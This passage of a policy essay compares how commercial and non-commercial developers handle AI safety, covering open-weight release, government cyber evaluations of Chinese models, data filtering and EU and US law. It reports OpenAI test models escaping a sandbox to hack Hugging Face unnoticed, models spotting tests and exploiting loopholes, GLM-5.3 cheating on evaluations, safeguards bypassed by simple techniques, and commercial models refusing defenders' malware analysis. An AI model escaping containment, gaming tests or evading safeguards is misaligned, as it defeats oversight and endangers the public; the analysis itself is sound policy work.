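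The index rates only companies, so it can't show whether non-commercial developers are more or less careful. All nine companies operate commercially, yet the best score is eight times the worst. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, differences in b between founders may matter more than whether founders can keep the profits. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and OpenAI's founders started it as a charity.

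The ratings depend heavily on what companies publish. The institute admits that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Rich companies can also afford staff to write long safety documents. An index like this would probably underrate a careful small charity that had no time for paperwork, though the charity might get credit for openness.

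Tests of how models behave avoid some of these problems. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that a new set of tests of AI agents found large differences between leading models, and that open-weight models did worst. This counts against open-weight developers, but it is weak evidence about non-commercial ones because companies make most of the leading open-weight models.

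### Does the need for income make companies more careful?

If a company's chatbot gives customers dangerous advice, they may leave, newspapers will write about it, and lawyers will see a company with enough money to be worth suing. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, claiming that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves before their suicides. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). They modelled their case on New Mexico's against Meta. The reviewers for the safety index also mention a jury finding of $375 million against Meta over children's safety.

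A volunteer group has much less to fear, since it has no sales to lose and so little money that it would hardly be worth suing. It also can't pay for a team to answer complaints around the clock. Companies fund much of the testing in the table above from their income, so removing profit would remove both a reason to test and the usual source of money for it.

But lawsuits and unhappy customers work better against harms that people can see and trace to a product than against rare disasters. A company can't lose more than it owns, however many people it hurts, so its owners have too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. The Future of Life Institute similarly writes that market forces often suffice for routine risks, while frontier threats take deliberate foresight. In its grades, seven of the nine companies did better on current harms than on existential safety, and the other two failed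 both. This fits the distinction but isn't conclusive, because controlling very powerful AI is also harder than stopping a chatbot from giving bad advice.

Income can also discourage testing, because a company that delays a release for more testing loses sales to its rivals. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Some of the revised promises depend on what competitors do. One of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

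The testing has gaps consistent with rushing. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad use inside the company. None of the nine companies ran a trial on its flagship model to measure how much it helps real people carry out harmful tasks, and almost none let outsiders independently review their own safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also pay some of their outside testers, who may worry about losing the work. One of the lawsuits against OpenAI alleges, but does not prove, that the company removed safeguards over time.

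Thorough testing is also getting harder, which makes impatience more harmful. Bengio and colleagues write that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer now needs more time to reach the same confidence. A charity could take that time if its donors were patient and its researchers weren't trying to beat another laboratory to a result.

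On the whole, commercial pressure seems to make companies better at preventing harms that upset customers or lead to lawsuits, but worse at waiting when a danger is uncertain. It doesn't fully explain the best testing in the table, which comes from two companies that have billions of dollars to spend and whose founders already worried about AI. DeepSeek and Mistral also need customers, and they do much less testing.

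A non-commercial frontier laboratory could keep most of that testing if a donor or government paid for it separately. The people training the model would have to be barred from spending that money, because they would nearly always prefer to use it for another experiment.

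## What follows when model weights are released to everyone

A developer can correct or withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but not one whose weights people have already downloaded. This applies to charities as well as companies. The risk of a release depends on what the model can do and on what people could already do without it.

### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block harmful requests, close accounts and improve its safeguards when somebody gets past them. It can also withdraw a faulty version. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b,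 which had more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone use it.

A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Refusals are trained into the weights, but users can cheaply alter the weights to remove them. Casper and colleagues write that people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when its purpose is harmless.

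According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Keeping weights secret is not complete protection either, because they can leak, as those of Meta's first Llama model did. A closed model can also do damage while only its developer is running it.

### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

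Outsiders have published clearer comparisons for hacking than for any other dangerous ability. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results from two kinds of test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suited a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

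The second was a long attack on simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to defeat, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. The table compares the two open-weight models with earlier closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed models on short tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" | Cost of a full run on the network |
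|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-to-seven-month estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's model, which did worse in the long attack than a closed model that was behind the frontier even at release. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it had fewer of them. It also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

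Both open-weight models were cheaper than the closed models they matched. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Claude Opus. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with DeepSeek, the weaker model. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI did not run the open-weight models on the developers' own services.

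The simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that the results did not show whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

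CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. It found the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a new ability, defenders can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability without safeguards.

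### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it between those dates and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

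The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. A model has to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it for 20 of the flaws on average.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The institutes switched off the safeguards on the American models, so they compared the models' abilities, not what ordinary customers can get from them. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is also less certain than the others because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

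Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier but clearly better than GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier. Whether this improvement made its release dangerous depends on how much it helped attackers.

### How to measure marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that a study of an open model's danger should measure its marginal risk. Showing that the model can help with a crime isn't enough if a search engine or an older program helps just as much. A full study would identify the threat and estimate how serious it is without open models, including how well existing defences work. It would then provide evidence of the risk open models add, assess how hard that added risk is to defend against, and state its assumptions. They concluded that the research at the time was too limited to establish the marginal risk of open models.

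In its simplest form,

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 20 criminal groups already use AI successfully and each does $1 million of damage a year. If a release raises the number of groups to 50, total damage rises to $50 million a year, but the marginal harm is $30 million. If defenders use the same model to prevent a fifth of the damage, the total falls to $40 million and the marginal harm to $20 million. If somebody else would have released an equally capable model six months later, the first release adds only half a year of that harm, or $10 million.

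The last step is awkward because every developer can excuse its own release by pointing to the next developer. If ten developers each release a model slightly better than the one before, each release may carry little marginal risk even though together they make crime much easier. A government setting rules for all developers should therefore assess the combined risk of the whole series.

Olmo 3 and Apertus add very little risk by this measure, but only as long as companies keep releasing stronger models.

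### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that no OpenAI employee had told them to and that the company didn't notice for several days.

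Hugging Face first tried using commercial American models in its investigation, but their safety restrictions stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code, according to Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. The company then used GLM-5.2, which it could run itself.

Supporters of open weights took this as proof that defenders need models they control. Nvidia argued that companies under attack can respond quickly only if they can inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own machines. Safety advocates drew the opposite conclusion. Perrigo reports that people in the industry generally think open models are three to six months behind the models that carried out the attack, so anyone might soon be able to download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

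Both arguments have some force, but neither settles whether developers should release their most capable models. Keeping the weights secret did not prevent the attack. Yet GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face despite being months behind the frontier, which suggests that defenders can benefit from open models without having the strongest ones. Closed companies could also check defenders' identities in advance and relax the restrictions for them, but an organisation that had never applied couldn't wait for approval in the middle of an attack. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give this kind of access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

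Constantin (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories published a letter defending open-weight AI on 24 July. They opposed a US ban on such models, after Axios reported that the government was considering banning the leading Chinese ones. By 27 July more than 50 companies had signed, including OpenAI and Google, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应开源争议，英伟达进一步牵头成立AI联盟* (吕, 2026). That day Nvidia also announced the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open tools for defence. Its members include Hugging Face, Dell and the security company CrowdStrike.

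Anthropic had not signed the letter and also stayed out of the alliance. Amodei called open models without dangerous abilities a public good, but he wanted governments to test every model above a certain capability level before release, whether open or closed. 吕 quotes unconvinced internet users, one of whom wrote that any model good at defence can also attack, and that Anthropic simply didn't want competition.

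### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security firms evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai presented the release as helping defenders, saying that an open world "must also have an open shield", and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) adds that Z.ai admitted it would have no control over what people did with the weights.

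On 29 September, Anthropic criticised the release of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The defenders' head start lasted less than five months, and Fasano and colleagues say they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

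Outside tests support the claim that GLM-5.3 is a capable hacker, but not that it equals the best closed models. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's broader index of hacking ability places it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security firm Irregular saw it complete multi-stage attacks, but also caught it cheating and breaking instructions. Cheating can make a model's test scores overstate its ability.

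Epoch AI also studied Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes before the corrected browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is an example of marginal risk, because attackers can now develop exploits during a delay that was once too short for most of them.

Nathan Lambert, who used to work on Ai2's models, replied to Anthropic in October. According to Blanco, he argued that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, and that this weakened the case for banning open models. This is fair evidence against an immediate disaster, but weaker evidence against smaller or slower harms, since attackers rarely reveal which model they used and Z.ai can't see what happens on other people's machines.

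In July, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that attackers already had frontier AI and that defenders needed the best open and closed models to keep up. If attackers could already do everything GLM-5.3 made possible, its marginal risk would be close to zero. But Anthropic's results suggest that a model without effective safeguards gives extra help to people who can't get past Claude's, so GLM-5.3 probably did add some risk. Nobody has measured how much damage it has caused or prevented.

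All of these companies have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers to cheap open ones. *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI* (Hsiao, 2026) mentions a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for tighter controls. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Huang has said that free AI increases demand for chips (*Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model*, International Business Times, 2026). Z.ai needs developers to notice its models. These interests are a good reason to trust the government institutes and Epoch AI more than any of the companies.

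Open AI development depends heavily on a few commercial backers. Jensen Huang has left Nvidia, and Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that his departure could weaken the open models he supported.

### The case for releasing weights

The most important argument for release is that it limits the power of whoever controls the best models. If advanced AI becomes necessary for business, government and defence, whoever controls the only good models can decide who may use them and for what. A company that keeps its weights private can raise its prices, change a model that other people rely on, or cut off a customer. People who have the weights can keep using the same model whatever the company decides.

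Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. He told Hall that restricting American developers would do little because malicious people could get similar models elsewhere.

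This argument partly answers the objection that release is irreversible. A company or government that gained a large enough lead in AI might also be impossible to dislodge. Someone who thinks that outcome is more likely than a catastrophic attack could reasonably accept the risks of open weights.

Releasing weights to everyone spreads power less widely than it sounds. Running one copy of Kimi K3 takes about 35 expensive chips, so a university or a medium-sized company can use it privately but most individuals can't. Organisations with more chips can run more copies. A country that relies on open weights also depends on someone else to keep making them.

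The other arguments are more practical. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to a supplier, and a small country can adapt one to its language. Researchers can study an open model's internals.

Security is the most disputed benefit. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, thinks this is exaggerated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

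Open models could help some defenders while leaving others more exposed to attack. A browser company can fix a flaw once and send the update to everyone, while a hospital with old equipment may wait years for a replacement. Biological weapons are harder to defend against because nobody can send people an update that protects them from a new disease. The argument that open models help defenders is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biology.

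### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If users can strip out a model's safeguards, a developer could try to make sure the model never learns the dangerous material in the first place. EleutherAI and AISI tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), the best-known experiment of its kind. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers filtered out text that could help with biological threats. Software flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a trained classifier then examined the flagged documents more closely.
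2. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, using filtered or unfiltered data.
3. They tested what the models knew, using questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge, and also tested unrelated abilities.
4. They played the attacker and tried to teach the missing knowledge back to the filtered models.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous material, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. The protection withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods did. Casper and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, report that other methods generally failed within several hundred steps when independent testers attacked them. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train a model, so even a charity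 could afford it.

A filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when the researchers gave it a text containing the answer. Models can now search the web for such texts, although one that knows little biology might be worse at finding and judging the right sources. Attackers can also keep training the model. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the hard part may be getting suitable text.

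Filtering seems to work best for a whole field of technical knowledge. It works poorly for general habits, such as refusing harmful requests, and for very narrow scientific topics. OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering may not help much against hacking either, because a model needs to understand software flaws to be good at fixing them. So it might make a future model that is capable in biology safer to release, but it would probably not have solved the problem with GLM-5.3.

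Filtering the training data also has to happen before pretraining. A public body that adapts another developer's base model can't remove what that model has already learned. A fully open developer would have to withhold the documents it removed, and perhaps the details of how it found them, so it could no longer publish everything.

### Sixteen unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 technical problems, in five groups, that make open-weight models hard to manage. They also read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded models released in 2025, each from a different organisation, to see which safeguards the developers described.

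| Group | Problems | An example | Developers out of ten that reported such work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Finding out which dangers filtering can prevent | 6 |
| Training models to resist tampering | 3 | Making a model forget something permanently | 0 |
| Testing altered models | 4 | Estimating the worst that a determined user could do | 1 |
| Releasing in stages | 3 | Keeping part of a model on the developer's server without making it too slow | 0 |
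| Tracing models after release | 3 | Marking a model in a way that survives changes to its weights | 0 |

Nine of the ten developers described no tests of how dangerous their models became after somebody altered them, though they may have done work they didn't report. This is arguably the most important test for an open-weight model, since anyone can alter it. OpenAI was the exception, and described its tests in a separate paper on gpt-oss.

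Casper and colleagues write that companies have limited incentives to solve these problems. A developer that makes its safeguards harder to remove pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who might otherwise have become victims. Its customers may even prefer a model they can alter freely. The developer also gains little if attackers can switch to a rival's less protected model. The work is risky for individual researchers because enough tampering will defeat any safeguard.

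A charity or public institute doesn't need customers to pay for this work. That probably helps explain why EleutherAI and a government institute carried out *Deep Ignorance*, which needed models trained from scratch purely as an experiment. But non-commercial developers still have to choose this work over building a better model, which may appeal more to researchers who want credit.

### What a promise of free release rules out

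The same weights are equally dangerous whether a charity or a company publishes them. A non-commercial developer may care more about strangers, but it can act on that concern only before release.

Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages. A developer can give access to a small group, watch for unexpected uses, improve the safeguards, and then decide whether to widen access. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 when it was still a charity, and Z.ai did so briefly with GLM-5.3. A project that has promised to release everything can delay a release, but it has given up the option of cancelling the release if the results are bad. EleutherAI avoided this problem by saying in advance that it would not release a model of unprecedented size.

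Lack of money can also push a project towards release. To offer monitored access, a developer has to run the model and pay people to look for misuse. Running one copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 would cost about $610,000 a year at $70 an hour, and a popular service would need many copies. Uploading the weights costs almost nothing by comparison. A company can recover the cost of monitored access from its customers, but a free project would need a donor or a public computing centre to pay for it.

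Defenders now have several months to prepare because the most capable models are closed. They would lose that time if every developer published its weights as soon as training finished, because attackers and defenders would get each new ability on the same day. Slower progress would partly make up for this. At 30% of the recent pace, six months of progress would take 20 months, so defenders would have longer to adapt to each model before the next one arrived. But they still couldn't use a new model to find flaws before attackers had it.

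A free project could keep that head start by promising to release each model only after it passed certain tests and defenders had used it for several months. It could do this without a profit motive and still make most models free in the end. But it would need money to run the model in the meantime, and somebody with the authority to refuse a release that its volunteers and donors expected.

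## Laws whose duties depend on revenue or on free release

A regulator could block a dangerous release even if a project's volunteers and donors wanted it. But the main AI laws in the European Union and the United States require less of some developers who give their models away or earn little. The EU's exemption depends on the terms of release, so companies can use it too. California and New York base their strictest duties on revenue, so even a rich charity may be exempt from them.

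### What free and open-source models escape in Europe

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a rough test for these models, which is whether training took more than 10²³ calculations. Ai2's largest Olmicro model falls just short of that, while BLOOM, Olmo 3 and Apertus exceed it.

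Developers who publish such a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from several duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

| Duty | Free and open-source model | The same, with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators, including test results | Exempt | Required |
| Give documents to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
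| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Does not apply | Required |

The European Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models help research and are already transparent. Weights reveal little about the training data, so the duties on data and copyright remain. The same reasoning could apply to testing, because weights don't show which tests the developer ran. But open developers don't have to document their tests for regulators.

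The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. It can also designate a smaller model with similar capabilities or impact. Open release doesn't exempt a model that poses systemic risk, because transparency doesn't make a dangerous model harmless.

The EU AI Act covers free models, including those from charities and public bodies, but only if the provider supplies them "in the course of a commercial activity". This condition might exempt some purely non-commercial projects, although the Commission's examples of putting a model on the market include uploading it to a public website. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) says that models developed for research can also be fully or partly exempt. A university that builds a model to study it therefore probably has a better case for exemption than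 one that invites the public to use its model.

People who adapt somebody else's model usually have no duties, because the Commission treats them as its developer only if they change it significantly. It suggests a threshold of one third of the original training compute. For Apertus, that would be about twice the compute used to train Olmo 3. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, so the threshold wouldn't apply to someone who did that.

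### How charging money can end the exemption

The Commission interprets charging broadly. Developers lose the exemption if they:

- let academics use the model for free but charge businesses or very large users;
- make people buy support or training to get access;
- offer the model only on their own website, and charge for access or show advertisements there;
- require users' personal data, except data used strictly for security.

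They can still sell optional extras, such as technical support or a premium version, as long as anyone can get and use the model for free.

Meta's Llama licence also fails the test, because the largest users need special permission. A licence that forbids commercial use fails too, so volunteers who use one to stop others profiting from their work would lose the exemption. But the Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights. BigScience's list of forbidden uses might therefore be acceptable under EU law, even though it conflicts with the Open Source Initiative's definition.

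These rules limit how a non-commercial developer can pay for its next model. A university could recover some of its costs by charging companies while letting academics use the model for free, but it would then have to do the extra paperwork. Selling optional access to a hosted copy avoids the paperwork, but the university would need staff and chips to run the service.

### Apertus and Kimi K3 under the European rules

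The original 70-billion-parameter Apertus took 6.7 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, about two thirds of the threshold for systemic risk. The Swiss team publishes the weights, data and code under a permissive licence, so the model should qualify for the exemption. The exemption also means the team doesn't need to appoint a representative in the EU, which it otherwise would because Switzerland isn't a member. Apertus would stay exempt even if Swisscom charged businesses to run it for them, because they could download it instead.

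Apertus 1.5 may be closer to the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because the Commission adds later training to the original total. If the 2 million chip-hours logged for its main stages yielded as much computation per hour as the original 6 million, the total would be about 9 × 10²⁴, and post-training would add more. If the total passed the threshold, the team would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. The team could argue that Apertus is far behind the most advanced models, but the stricter duties would apply until the Commission agreed.

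Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost certainly doesn't qualify for the exemption. At six calculations per parameter per token, a model that used 100 billion of its parameters for each token would pass 10²⁵ calculations after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Apertus trained on. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and was close to the frontier when its weights came out. Moonshot sells access to the model, but that doesn't disqualify it, since anyone can download it. If Moonshot made a much weaker model and released it on acceptable terms, it could get the same exemption as a university.

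The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A charity with no turnover could therefore face a fine larger than the $12 million worth of computing that went into Apertus. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but this would not remove copies of open weights that people had already downloaded.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is too early to know whether the powers have made anyone more careful.

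### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest duties are for "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, including the revenue of any organisations they control or that control them. A large developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results when it releases a model.

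A developer with less revenue has fewer duties. It must publish a basic report, with facts such as the model's languages and intended uses, and report serious safety incidents. It also must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish employees who raise concerns. The state can fine only large developers, but employees of a smaller one can sue over retaliation.

On 27 March 2026, New York's governor signed an amended version of the state's frontier AI law that closely follows California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds as California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It exempts Empire AI, a state-backed group that provides computing for research, and academic research at accredited universities in New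 York State. The exemption wouldn't cover Ai2 or a Swiss university. California's law has no equivalent exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Neither state exempts open-weight models or forbids their release. Both require large developers to protect weights from theft, but only until they publish them.

California also plans to help public developers. SB 53 sets up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would preferably belong to the University of California. The work depends on state funding.

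### What a rich nonprofit with no revenue would owe

Suppose a charity has a large fund from an earlier donation, earns less than $500 million a year, and uses part of the fund to train an open-weight model with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations. The table compares the charity's duties with those of a company that releases an identical model.

| Law | Charity with little or no revenue | Company with revenue over $500 million |
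|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All duties for systemic risk; fines up to €15 million | The same duties; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | Basic report; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection; no state fines | The same, plus a published safety plan and risk assessments; fines up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Basic report; incident reports within 72 hours; no fines for breaking these rules | The same, plus a published safety plan, risk assessments and a fee; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

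The American results could change if donations count as revenue. Charities usually record donations as revenue in their accounts, but neither California's law nor New York's defines "gross revenues". If donations do count, a charity that received $1 billion last year might be a large developer this year and a small one next year, even if it still had most of the money.

OpenAI probably couldn't avoid the stricter rules by training its models inside its charity. The charity appoints the company's directors, so the company's revenue would probably still count. An independent charity funded by the same company might escape the rules. A startup that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing might also escape them, since investment isn't revenue.

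### The American dispute over restricting open weights

The federal government has been less consistent. In July 2026, as Chinese open-weight models became more popular, it considered making them harder for American companies to use. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that officials were considering restrictions on government purchases, regulatory pressure and security warnings instead of an outright ban. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on a list that would have effectively blocked American access to their technology.

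On 4 August, the Trump administration told leading AI companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the government would ask companies to submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. It could still review open-weight models if their abilities improved sharply. Nine days after the announcement, the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026).

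The original plan was a strange way to reduce risk, because testing before release matters most for models that developers can't withdraw. CAISI had tested one such model, Kimi K3, before its release just weeks earlier.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, makes a better argument against banning open weights. He acknowledges that some safety experts expect a ban, but argues that it would leave the world dependent on Chinese models with weaker safeguards. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. Even $10 billion would be about 66 times Ai2's five-year award. But the government would pay only on delivery, so a charity would first have to find the money for training, which companies with investors could do more easily.

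Export controls are another option, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can work only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

### Three bills and a proposed safe harbour

Members of Congress have also put forward three proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. The AI news publication Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They would affect open and non-commercial developers differently:

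- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before the release of an advanced model. If it covered open weights, a charity that had promised to publish its model might have to break that promise.
- **The SAFE AI Act** would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions. Open developers would need to know whether this included copies that strangers had altered. A charity with few assets might be unable to pay for the damage, or might decide not to publish at all.
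- **The FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards, so small developers would probably have fewer rules to follow. The government could still block a particular model that it considered dangerous.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* instead proposes a safe harbour, or protection from competition law, for companies that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. AI companies want this protection so they can cooperate against threats such as the theft of their models.

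This could give defenders time to use a new model before its weights became public. It would also give universities better models to build on, though governments might then see less reason to fund their own. The schedule could put evaluators under pressure to approve a model that developers and customers were expecting. The bargain would also do little to attract a charity that does not want to cooperate with competitors in ways that might break the law.

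### Whether small or free projects should be exempt

A small project can't afford the safety staff of a company like OpenAI, and it adds little risk while stronger models are freely available. Heavy paperwork would mostly take Olmicro's time away from research. California's legislators accepted this argument and said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier.

The argument is much weaker for a project that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations. A training run of that size would cost about $185 million, so anyone who can afford one can also afford to test the result. A month's work by eleven experts at Ai2's postdoctoral salary would add less than 0.1% to that cost. Because the compute threshold already exempts small projects, the revenue threshold mainly exempts rich ones that don't sell much.

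A developer's revenue doesn't change how dangerous its model is. California's legislators partly conceded this, writing that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require new laws. Their law, SB 53, excludes the risk from information a model provides if people could already find similar information elsewhere. Other AI models don't count as sources, so a developer can't dismiss a risk just because a competitor's model gives the same answers.

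Compute is a better guide to danger than revenue, but it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ calculations to train with 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later. After two years it would need 2.8 × 10²⁴, less than half of what was used to train Apertus. A charity could then build a model as capable as one covered by the American laws without having any duties under them. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were already trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations.

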